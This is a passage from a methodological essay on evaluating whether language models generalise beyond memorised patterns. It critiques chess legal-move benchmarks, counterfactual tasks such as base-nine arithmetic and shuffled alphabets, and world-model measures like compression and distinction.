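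The difference between the two losses shows how much worse a model plays in unfamiliar positions more usefully than the ratio does. The ratio is also unreliable when the loss in familiar positions is close to zero, because a single illegal move in 500 familiar positions adds two points to the average. Pleiss and colleagues repeated their analysis using the moves GPT-5 gave in UCI notation and a shallower engine search. At moderate reasoning, the two losses were 9.29 and 286.80, and the ratio rose from 25.5 to 30.9 even though GPT-5's skill hadn't changed.

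Illegal-move rates show the same problem. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 258 times as high on the random-piece boards as on familiar boards, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 33 times as high. By that ratio, Gemini generalised much worse, although it made fewer illegal moves than Claude on all three sets.

Differences can mislead too. In the UCI results, GPT-3.5 had an average loss of 648 on familiar positions and 989 on random-piece positions. The difference of 341 and the ratio of 1.5 are both smaller than GPT-5's at minimal reasoning, because GPT-3.5 did so badly on the familiar positions that it had little room to get worse. The tester should therefore publish the score for each set as well as any measure of the gap.

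The paper's measure of what reasoning achieves has a more serious flaw. For each set of positions, the researchers divided the percentage reduction in loss by the number of tokens GPT-5 used. The result was 22.5% per 1,000 tokens on familiar positions, 7.2% on random-move positions and 3.8% on random-piece positions. They take this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation.

But a loss can't fall by more than 100%. GPT-5 used an average of 16,953 tokens on each random-piece position, compared with 3,426 on each familiar one. Even if it had found the engine's best move on every random-piece board, its loss would have fallen by only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, so those boards would have ranked last on this measure however well GPT-5 had played. In centipawns, the familiar boards rank last, with each 1,000 tokens cutting the loss by about 12, compared with 36 on random-move boards and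 32 on random-piece boards.

### Comparing models with random play

Centipawn loss also depends on how much a player can lose in a given position. A careless move might lose the equivalent of half a pawn in a normal opening, but a queen on a board full of undefended pieces. To adjust for this, Pleiss and colleagues calculated the average centipawn loss of a player who chooses legal moves at random, and compared each model with that player on the same set of positions.

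With illegal moves scored as a loss of 1,000, the GPT models without extra reasoning did worse than random play on every set, except for GPT-5 on familiar positions. This comparison favors the random player, which knows the rules perfectly and never receives the penalty. The researchers therefore also compared legal moves alone, dividing the model's average loss by the random player's. On familiar positions, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns per legal move, about a quarter of the random player's loss. On the random-piece boards, none of the GPT models beat random play without extra reasoning.

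The second comparison isn't quite fair, because the two averages cover different positions. The random player's average includes all 500 boards, while GPT-5's includes only the 150 on which it made a legal move. GPT-3.5 made only about 30 legal moves. The models' legal moves also came disproportionately from boards without checks. A player in check may have only one legal move, in which case the random player always makes the best move. Such forced replies lower the random player's average but may be missing from the models' averages.

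The tester can avoid this by calculating the random player's average loss only on the boards where the model made a legal move. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't adjust for how hard the good moves are to find. Two boards might each have one good move and 29 terrible ones, so a random player would do equally badly on both. But the good move might be an obvious capture on one board and, on the other, a quiet move whose benefit only appears four moves later.

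### Answers that ran out of room

Claude Opus 4.6's illegal-move rate on the random-piece boards, the hardest set, includes the 200 answers that hit the output limit. The limit cut off only one answer on a random-move board and none on familiar boards. The researchers didn't have to set a limit for the other models.

All the answers that reached the limit began with written-out reasoning, although the prompt asked only for the move and a short justification in a fixed format. When Claude followed the instructions and gave a legal move, its median answer was 119 tokens long. Claude therefore seems to have used the answer, the only space it had, to work through the harder boards, and the researchers counted nearly all of those attempts as illegal moves.

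The rate of 54.3% without these answers isn't necessarily what Claude would have scored with more room, because the boards it chose to reason about were probably harder than average, so a range is safer. Claude gave 163 illegal answers without hitting the limit. If it had found a legal move on all the other boards, its rate would have been 163/500, or 32.6%. If more room had helped on none of them, the rate would have stayed at 72.0%. Even the lower figure is about 15 times its rate on familiar positions, so the limit can't explain the whole gap.

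Epoch AI ran into the same problem. In October 2026 Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budget on the chess puzzles without giving a move, and recommended reporting these failures separately from wrong answers. In its new version, Epoch AI prompts the model to continue if it reaches its output limit, and gives it up to a million tokens per puzzle. If the model uses those up too, it has to answer immediately at its lowest reasoning effort, and the software marks the answer as forced. The marks are useful because a forced answer is weak evidence of what the model can do at its normal setting.

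Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) is a similar test based on an undisclosed game. It records a response with no readable move as unanswered and one with an illegal move as incorrect. Neither earns credit, but readers can see which problem the model had.

### How the test writes the board

Pleiss and colleagues presented every position in FEN, and some FENs may be harder for a model to read than others. Before a model processes text, a program called a *tokenizer* divides it into tokens, and common sequences of characters often become a single token. The sequence "rnbqkbnr", which describes Black's back row at the start of a game, might need only a few tokens, while an unusual row such as "2q1N1pb" might break into many small tokens that the model has rarely seen together.

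If so, the model could have made some of its illegal moves on the random boards by misreading the board and then applying the rules correctly to the wrong position. Pleiss and colleagues didn't test this. They argue that a model that can read only familiar strings is relying too much on familiar patterns. That is true, but writing the board differently could fix a reading mistake without teaching the model anything about chess.

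A tester can check whether the model misread the FEN by asking it to list every piece and its square before it moves. If the list is correct and the move is still illegal, misreading isn't a good explanation. The tester can also repeat the test with the board written as a list in plain words, which makes a random board look less unusual as text.

The notation of the answer also affects the measured rate of illegal moves. The models gave each move in both ordinary notation and UCI. At minimal reasoning, GPT-5's illegal-move rate on the random-move boards was 28.8% in ordinary notation and 21.0% in UCI. On the random-piece boards, it was 70.0% and 65.0%. Some of the answers counted as illegal only in ordinary notation may have been ambiguous, such as "Nd2" when two knights could go there, because the program that read that notation rejected ambiguous moves. The overall pattern was the same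 in both notations.

### A fairer comparison

To find out whether unfamiliarity itself causes illegal moves, a tester needs familiar and unfamiliar positions that are otherwise as alike as possible. Random boards are a poor choice because they have too many checks and too few of the features of normal games. Real games are better, as long as the tester deliberately looks for positions with checks.

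Familiar checks are easy to find. The check on b5 in the earlier example is a standard opening move that masters have played many times. For unfamiliar checks, the tester can use recent games. In October 2026, Marcus, a chess programmer (not Gary Marcus), tested three bots that imitate human play. The test used 30,000 positions from Lichess games played in September, after the training data of all three bots ended (Marcus, 2026, *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*). But players repeat the same openings every day, so a new game still contains many old positions. The tester has to look up each position and keep only those that haven't occurred before.

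This gives four groups of positions: familiar and unfamiliar, each with and without a check. If a model makes illegal moves in 11% of familiar positions with a check, 12% of unfamiliar ones with a check, and fewer than 1% of positions without a check, its problem is with checks. If it makes illegal moves in 1% of familiar positions with a check and 12% of unfamiliar ones, then unfamiliarity matters, at least when following the rules takes more work. The existing data on GPT-5 fit either possibility. A tester would need about 430 positions in each group to distinguish reliably between error rates of 5% and 10%.

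The tester should also match each unfamiliar position with a familiar one that has the same number of legal moves. The familiar positions in the test by Pleiss and colleagues had 26 on average, and most were close to that. The random-piece positions averaged 20 but varied widely, because a check leaves very few legal moves while an open board with a queen and two rooks allows dozens. Ideally the two positions would also have the same number of moves that only look legal, such as the 24 that fail to end the check on b5. Otherwise, a legal move could still be much easier to guess in one position than in the other.

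Pleiss and colleagues argue that nobody can build unfamiliar positions that match familiar ones in every other way, because being unusual is part of what makes a position unfamiliar. They are probably right, but a test can rule out a particular explanation without perfect matches. They suggest a future test that uses rare but reachable positions matched on material and number of legal moves.

Finally, the tester should use fresh positions for each run. Pleiss and colleagues have published their 1,500 boards, so a later model could have been trained on them, which would make a high score hard to interpret. Epoch AI hides the rules and positions of its mystery game so that developers can't prepare for them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the positions are fair. Publishing the program that generates the positions avoids both problems, because anyone can inspect the method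 and produce a new set. Epoch AI's chess program found a suitable puzzle about once in every five simulated games, so new ones are easy to generate.

Using new positions adds some random variation to the score. With 500 positions and an illegal-move rate of around 12%, the same model's rate could easily differ by up to four percentage points between two sets. To compare a new model with an older one, a tester should therefore run both on the new set instead of reusing the older model's earlier score.

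## Changing the rules or the notation of a familiar task

A tester who can't see a model's training data can change one rule or convention of a familiar task. In the resulting *counterfactual task*, a memorised answer is wrong, so the tester doesn't have to guess which cases the model has seen, as they would with new positions under the usual rules. The unchanged task provides a comparison, because a model that applies a general method should do about equally well on both versions if they are equally difficult.

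### What a memorised answer would do

A *new surface* changes how a task looks but not its rules, as when the objects in a puzzle are renamed or a chess position is shown upside down. Strictly, a task with a new surface isn't counterfactual, because a memorised answer is still right once the model translates it into the new form.

A *new convention* changes what the symbols mean. In base nine, there is no digit 9, and the columns are worth 1, 9 and 81 instead of 1, 10 and 100. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, 7 + 2 makes one nine and no units, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, which gives 100. We can check this by converting the two numbers to base ten, where they are 25 and 56. Their sum is 81, which is written 100 in base nine.

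Wrong answers to this sum help identify the model's mistake. A model that answers 89 has used base ten, and one that answers 90 has missed the second carry. An answer of 108 suggests that the model read both numbers as base ten, added them to get 89, and then converted 89 to base nine.

A *new rule* changes which actions are allowed. Suppose the knights and bishops swap places at the start of a chess game, so White's knights begin on c1 and f1. After 1. e4 e5, the usual move 2. Nf3 becomes illegal and 2. Ng3 becomes legal. The change is mild because it affects where the pieces start but not how they move.

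### The original tests

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, introduced this design with 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, drawing and music. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
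| Two-digit addition | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions reversed | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for the number on the cards reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
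| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

The last column gives results for a *comprehension check*, a simpler question about the changed version that tests whether the model took in the change. For example, in base nine, where 20 follows 18, the researchers asked which number comes after a given one.

GPT-4's 90% on that check is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ignored base nine would score 50%. Half the questions used numbers ending in 0, and the number after 20, for example, is 21 in either base. Claude 1.3 scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%, so their poor results on the sums may show only that they hadn't understood the base. GPT-4 may have got as few as 80% of the questions where the base matters right, which is still about twice its score on the sums.

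The compass task gives the clearest evidence of a model understanding a change but not applying it. GPT-4 had to give the new coordinates of north, south, east and west in the same answer as the objects' locations. It always gave the right coordinates for the directions, but it placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of rooms. Guessing would have placed them correctly in about 17%, so GPT-4 probably often used the usual directions instead.

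The chess result is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues chose openings that were legal from one starting position and illegal from the other, so the swap reversed every correct answer. If GPT-4 had ignored the swap and otherwise judged the openings as accurately as before, it would have scored about 12%. It scored 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It may have guessed, or used the old starting position for some openings and the new one for others.

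The changed version can also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Every base-nine sum in the test required carrying, because the researchers excluded sums with the same answer in both bases. In base ten, about a quarter of random two-digit sums need no carrying. This difference explains very little of GPT-4's drop in accuracy, because even if all its base-ten mistakes were on sums with carrying, it would have got about 98% of those sums right.

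Difficulty matters more in the music task, where the model had to name a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.9%, and part of that drop may come from the extra step.

Wu and colleagues don't claim that the models only recited. Models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the changed one too. GPT-4's 38.6% accuracy in base nine also can't come from memorised base-ten answers, because those were always wrong. GPT-4 did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven. The researchers see this as a sign that its accuracy depended partly on how often each base appeared in its training data.

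### Newer models and worked examples

Worked examples raised GPT-4's low accuracy in base nine from 38.6% with no examples to 48.1% with one, 79.7% with four, and 88.4% with sixteen. Sixteen examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sums, so they must have helped GPT-4 use a method it could already partly carry out. A tester should therefore try the changed task both with and without examples before concluding that a model can't do it.

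These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence of how today's reasoning models would do on the same tasks. In ICLWorld, a more recent related test, GPT-6 Astra answered questions about made-up rules far more reliably than it completed tasks with them. This resembles the 2023 gap between performance on the comprehension checks and on the tasks, though, as noted earlier, some of those runs may have failed for other reasons.

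### The same puzzle in disguise

*PlanBench* (2022) includes Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of the block-stacking puzzles described earlier. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", stacking it becomes "overcome", and taking it off another block becomes "feast". The earlier four-step plan for taking block B from under block A and putting it on top becomes "feast A from B, succumb A, attack B, overcome B from A".

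The prompt lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes, so the model has all the information it needs. For example, the model can attack an object only if "Province object", "Planet object" and "Harmony" are all true. These stand for a block with nothing on top, a block on the table, and an empty hand. The two versions would be equally hard for a program that uses only the stated rules.

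*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested models without built-in reasoning on plain puzzles and on disguised ones. The best of them on the plain puzzles, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%, but none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. Models of this kind had done about as badly when the benchmark first appeared.

Reasoning models brought the first large improvement. With one example in the prompt, a model from OpenAI's o1 family solved 247 of 600 disguised puzzles, or 41%, taking an average of 82 seconds on each. But o1-preview had solved nearly all the plain ones, so the disguise still made a large difference. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. The o1 models are now two years old, so the 41% doesn't show what current models can do.

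A model may fail the disguised version because it needs familiar words to find a plan, or because the everyday meanings of "attack" and "feast" mislead it. Replacing the names with meaningless strings removes the second possible cause. *LLMs Still Can't Plan* suggests giving the model the translation back into ordinary block-stacking terms as another test. If the model can combine translating with planning, most of the gap should disappear.

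### Turning the chessboard

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate about 3,000 chess positions in centipawns, and then to evaluate a transformed version of each. They report that GPT-5.1's error rose by over 600% when they rotated the board, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed highly consistent. They conclude that GPT-5.1 relied on familiar patterns.

A rotated board isn't always equivalent to the original, because pawns move in only one direction. Turning a board upside down without changing the colours puts White's unmoved pawns one step from promotion. The other pieces move the same way in every direction, so rotating a board without pawns changes nothing important. Song and colleagues used only boards without pawns for this test. They describe the rotation as 90° in one place and 180° in another, but either is fair on such boards.

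The table shows which transformations preserve a position when neither side can castle.

| Transformation | With pawns | Without pawns |
|---|---|---|
| Swap left and right | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate by 90° or 180° | No | Yes |
| Swap the colours and whose turn it is | No | Yes |
| Swap the colours and whose turn it is, and flip the board top to bottom | Yes | Yes |

Even swapping only left and right affects castling, because the king moves from e1 to d1 and the rules don't allow castling from there. Song and colleagues' mirror test kept the right to castle, so some of its pairs weren't strictly equivalent. They also don't mention flipping the board when they describe the colour swap, and without that flip the test would be unfair on any board with pawns.

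The reported sixfold rise doesn't show how much rotating the board increased GPT-5.1's error, because it compares a measure of accuracy with a measure of consistency. GPT-5.1's evaluations of ordinary positions differed from those of the engine Stockfish by an average of 362 centipawns. Its evaluations of the original and rotated boards differed from each other by an average of 2,531 centipawns.

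A better comparison uses the same measure throughout. The table gives the average difference, in centipawns, between a model's own two evaluations.

| Model | Left and right swapped | Colours swapped | Board rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 196 | 199 | 627 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 95 | 368 | 726 |
| GPT-5.1 | 181 | 217 | 2,531 |

GPT-5.1 was much less consistent than Claude under rotation, but the two were about equally consistent in the other four tests. All six models did worst on rotation. Claude's difference there was 627 centipawns, which is more than the value of a rook.

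That may have as much to do with the positions as with the rotation. Without pawns, many positions are either dead draws or forced wins, and centipawns are a poor way to score a forced win. One of the paper's examples has a white king and rook against a lone black king, where White can always force checkmate. A model might reasonably score this as 500, or as 10,000 to indicate mate. If it switched between those two scores on a quarter of the boards, its average difference would be 2,375 centipawns even if every score correctly showed White winning. Capping scores at 1,000 or asking for the chance of winning would reduce this problem.

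The test also lacks a control for the fact that models can give different answers to the same question. A tester should submit the original board twice and subtract the difference between those two answers from the difference under rotation. Memorised positions are also unlikely to explain the difference under rotation, because the original boards came from long sequences of random moves and were probably about as unfamiliar to the models as the rotated ones.

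Testers can easily misread such results, as Song and colleagues did with one colour swap. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the original position, which White was winning, at +8,500 and the swapped position at −30,000. Song and colleagues treat this change from winning to losing as a collapse. But the test asked for every score from White's point of view, so the score should have become negative once Black was winning, and Gemini got only its size wrong.

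Changing the notation seemed to matter less. GPT-5.1's evaluations differed by only 48 centipawns on average when the researchers described a position in words instead of FEN. However, their sample description ends with the statement that the position slightly favours White. If the other descriptions also included an evaluation, the models didn't have to work one out from the board.

### Languages with unfamiliar rules

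In the tests so far, a drop in performance can show that a model relies partly on familiarity. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for successes that familiarity can't explain. It challenges the strong claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to appear together.

The researchers used plain English to describe fictional languages that combined rare features with others not found in real languages. They gave no examples of correct output, so a model couldn't copy a pattern from the prompt. They designed the rules so that ordinary patterns of wording would often lead to a wrong answer. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule, and nearly every rule had three differently worded prompts.

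One group of tests checked whether the model was following an instruction or repeating the prompt. Mentioning a word can make a model more likely to use it, so the researchers compared prompts that mentioned a feature with prompts that told the model to use it. Another group changed which words the model should treat as related. In the third, the model translated into the fictional languages, and the researchers compared its translations with an answer key.

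At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules, most of the models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without its thinking mode, so the successes didn't depend on the newest models.

An exact match to a complex translation is much stronger evidence than a shift in the right direction, which could come from partly following the rule. It is also hard to explain as reciting, though nobody outside OpenAI can check what GPT-4o's training data contained. But the study was designed to show that such successes exist, not to measure how often they occur. A few correct translations refute the claim that models can *never* follow an unfamiliar rule, but they are compatible with the drops that Wu and colleagues found, which show that models may not do so reliably.

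### The shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people would change i j k l to i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

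*Response* (2023), by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, challenged this by changing the order of the alphabet. Their alphabet begins x y l k w b f z and later includes j r q a h v g. If q a h v becomes q a h g, the last letter has moved one place along, so k w b f should become k w b z. A model using the ordinary alphabet would answer k w b g. GPT-3 did worse on these puzzles, some of which moved a letter two places instead of one.

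Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test. They shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the puzzles to about 260 people and three GPT models. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% of the simplest puzzles right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the unfamiliar ones, especially the symbols.

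The finding that people, unlike models, cope with a strange alphabet applies mainly to the simplest puzzles. On harder puzzles, where the second string also differed in another way, such as running backwards, people got 35.8% right and GPT-4 27.1%, and people did much worse with symbols too. Lewis and Mitchell didn't test reasoning models or ask the models to work step by step.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To see that a letter has moved two places, the model has to find both letters' positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and solved 40 of 60 puzzles with letters one place apart and 30 of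 60 with letters two places apart. This was about as well as people did in the same experiment, and much better than GPT-4 did without code.

Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check partly answers the counting objection. They asked the models which letter comes just before or after another in the shuffled alphabet, and accuracy was generally high. But a puzzle may require several such steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will get five in a row right only 77% of the time. So a model can do well on the check and still fail much more often on the puzzles, even if it understands the analogy.

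Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it couldn't use code. When it could, they also let it reason at length and asked again whenever it declined to answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. Their best evidence that counting mattered comes from ten puzzles that continued a sequence by skipping a letter. GPT-4 used code to measure the gap between the letters in only one of them, and that was the only one it got right.

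Scoring also affects these results, because an answer can be marked wrong even though it follows a valid rule. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but a solver could also swap the second and fourth letters. For the next string, h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's wrong answers when using code followed a valid alternative rule like this. The figure for people in Lewis and Mitchell's data was 39%.

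Trouble with counting can't explain all the models' difficulties with changed puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits in which the solver fills in a missing entry, normally in the bottom-right corner. When they moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 had correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a sample grid. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference for either GPT-4 or people.

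A blank in the last position suits a model trained to continue text, because the rest of the grid comes before the answer. Moving the blank removes that advantage without changing the patterns in the grid. GPT-4's drop in performance therefore suggests that it depended on the usual layout, even where counting wasn't the problem.

For the shuffled alphabet, a tester could separate the two explanations by adding a condition that Webb and colleagues left out, in which the model can reason at length but can't run code. If the model scored as well as it did with code, it would have needed room to reason. If its score stayed low but rose when it was given a numbered list of the letters, trouble with counting would be the better explanation.

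## Testing whether a model keeps track of the situation over many steps

Most of the tests so far judge one answer at a time. A model that is given only a record of past actions, such as the move list of a chess game, also has to work out the current state from that record, which researchers call *state tracking*. A model can do very well on the most obvious test of this without tracking anything. In that test, researchers stop the record at many points, ask the model for the next action each time, and measure how often the action is legal.

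### A guesser that is almost always legal

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game like Connect 4 in which two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns. Play continues until the grid is full, even if a player gets four in a row, and the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. The state is therefore just the number of discs in each column.

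Suppose the grid is 1,000 rows high and a model chooses one of the seven columns at random on every turn, ignoring the board completely. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and the guess can be illegal only if at least one column is full. The share of states with no full column is

(1000/1001)<sup>7</sup> ≈ 99.3%

so the guesser is certain to make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

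Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with a perfect score, meaning that it allows exactly the legal next actions after every possible history, has recovered all the rules. But a nearly perfect score doesn't mean that the model has nearly recovered them, because different states can allow the same next actions. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a grid with 999 discs in the third column allows the same seven moves as an empty grid. The difference appears only when someone tries to drop a second disc into that column.

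The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that if two states really differ, some sequence of actions is possible from one but not from the other. A tester therefore has to look far enough ahead to find such a sequence.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into two measures. *Compression* measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. *Distinction* measures whether it tells apart histories that lead to different states.

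A small version of the game, with two columns that can each hold three discs, shows how the measures work. The histories AB and BA both leave one disc in each column. If a model allows AA as a continuation after AB but not after BA, it fails at compression.

The history AA leaves two discs in column A and none in column B. Both columns are open after AA and after AB, so the legal next moves are the same in both states. But column A has room for one more disc after AA and two more after AB. Six continuations show the difference: AA, ABA, BAA, ABBA, BABA and BBAA. All are legal after AB, but after AA, only the last move of each is illegal. Vafa and colleagues call such a set the *boundary* between two states.

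Let *B* be the boundary under the true rules, and *D* the set of all continuations that the rules allow after the first history but not after the second. Let *B<sub>m</sub>* and *D<sub>m</sub>* be the same two sets according to the model. The scores are then

recall = |*B* ∩ *D<sub>m</sub>*| / |*B*|

precision = |*B<sub>m</sub>* ∩ *D*| / |*B<sub>m</sub>*|

where the bars stand for the number of continuations in a set and ∩ for those that two sets share. Recall is the share of real differences that the model recognises, and precision is the share of the model's supposed differences that are real.

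Suppose a model correctly separates the two histories on AA, ABA and BAA but misses the three longer continuations. It also allows BBB after AB but not after AA, which is the wrong way round. Its recall is 3/6, or 0.5, and its precision is 3/4, or 0.75.

If both histories lead to the same state, there are no real differences to find, so recall doesn't apply. Precision is 1 if the model treats the two histories alike and 0 otherwise. The compression score averages this precision over many such pairs.

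A tester needs both measures. The random guesser allows every continuation after every history, so it gets a perfect score on compression but a recall of 0 on distinction. A model that treated every history as a new state could do well on distinction and fail on compression.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to models trained on directions for New York taxi rides. Each training example gave a starting point and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions such as "north" or "southeast". The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest route for each ride, another from the shortest routes after the researchers added artificial traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

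All three models seemed to have learned the city's layout. They gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new trips, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The table shows their results on the new measures.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
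| Shortest, with traffic | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random walks told different states apart almost perfectly. But in about half of cases, it failed to treat two routes as equivalent when they led to the same intersection and had the same destination. When the researchers looked only one turn ahead, the model scored 100% on this second measure, called compression, so no next-step test could have found the problem.

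The compression scores may make the models' behaviour look worse than it is, because the test is very strict. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations for each pair of routes, and a single disagreement meant failure. If disagreements were spread evenly, a model that disagreed with itself on 2.3% of continuations would score 0.50, and one that disagreed on 7.4% would score 0.10.

The test also suited one model better than the others. The histories were random walks, which were not in the training data of the models trained on shortest routes. Those models' low scores may therefore reflect unfamiliar histories as well as a poor map.

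The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They started from the real intersections and added a new street only when a route couldn't be valid without one. The map from the random-walk model contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. For comparison, the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random slips.

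### What counts as allowing a continuation

A language model gives almost every continuation some probability, so the tester needs a cut-off to decide which ones the model "allows". Vafa and colleagues used 1% for each step. If a model gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another, it allows the turn only after the first, which counts as a failure of compression.

The choice of cut-off matters a great deal for the random-walk model, as these results from a smaller run show.

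| Minimum probability for each step | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest cut-off, the model allows so much that it begins to resemble the random guesser, but at 0.01% it does fairly well on both measures. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model has an incoherent map at every cut-off. This is convincing for the models trained on shortest routes, whose recall never rose above 0.34. For the random-walk model, how incoherent the map looks depends heavily on the cut-off the tester picks, so testers should report these measures at several cut-offs.

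### Detours

The taxi study also included a more practical test that needs no cut-off. The model gave directions one turn at a time, and at each step there was a fixed chance that the researchers would replace its turn with a random legal one that still left the destination within reach. The table gives the share of trips that the model completed with a valid route.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
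|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of trips should include at least one. The model's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that it usually failed after a single detour, when a driver with a map would find another route.

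Vafa and colleagues note that the random-walk model did best both with detours and on their measures. But it completed every trip with 10% detours even though its compression score was only 0.50. Its ability to tell different places apart seems to have mattered more for rerouting than its failure to treat equivalent routes alike.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues then tested the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random legal games and the other on championship games. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, and it completed at least 96% of its games without an illegal move however many detours the researchers added. The championship model scored 0.00 and 0.27 on the same measures. When there were no detours, it completed every game, but it completed only 66% when random legal moves replaced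 1% of its own, and 5% when they replaced 10%. This weakness was hard to see from its legal-move rate in ordinary games, which was about 95%.

Some of the championship model's low scores may arise because good players avoid certain legal moves. If the model gives such a move a probability below the cut-off, the measures count it as a move the model has classed as illegal. The detour results don't depend on the cut-off, and they show that the model did have trouble once a game departed from the usual moves.

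The researchers tested general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating plans that fit all the statements so far. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2, C is in seat 3" leave the same single plan, so a model should accept or reject the same further statements after either pair. The researchers prompted each model to reason step by step before answering whether a new statement was possible.

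GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one possible plan, but it scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, which contradicts the paper's statement that none exceeded 40%.

A model that answered by tossing a coin would score about 0.03 for compression, because the test used five statements for each pair of prompts and counted any disagreement as a failure. It would score 0.25 for recall, because it would have to accept a statement after one prompt and reject it after the other. GPT-4 did much better on both measures, but its compression score is what we would expect from a model that gave inconsistent answers on about 27% of statements. GPT-3.5's recall of 0.18 was no better than chance. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, and none was a reasoning model, so we can infer little from these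 results about how current models would do.

### Opponents that provoke mistakes

Another way to test state tracking is to search for a sequence of legal moves that leads the model to break the rules. One example is enough to show that the model doesn't always follow them. The opponent in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, described earlier, does this by looking one move ahead. It plays White, and for each legal move, it looks up the model's most likely illegal reply and the probability of that reply. If those probabilities are 2%, 9% and 31% for three moves, it plays the third. The model's reply may still be legal, in which case the opponent tries again on its next turn.

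Results for a model trained on ten million random games show how much the opponent matters. On ordinary test games, 99.86% of its moves were legal. The researchers then started 1,000 games with ten moves from the model's training data and varied who chose White's moves.

| White's moves | Games with an invalid reply | Illegal move | Wrongly declared end of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, with illegal ones corrected | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
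| Random legal moves | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| Chosen to provoke an illegal reply | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% |

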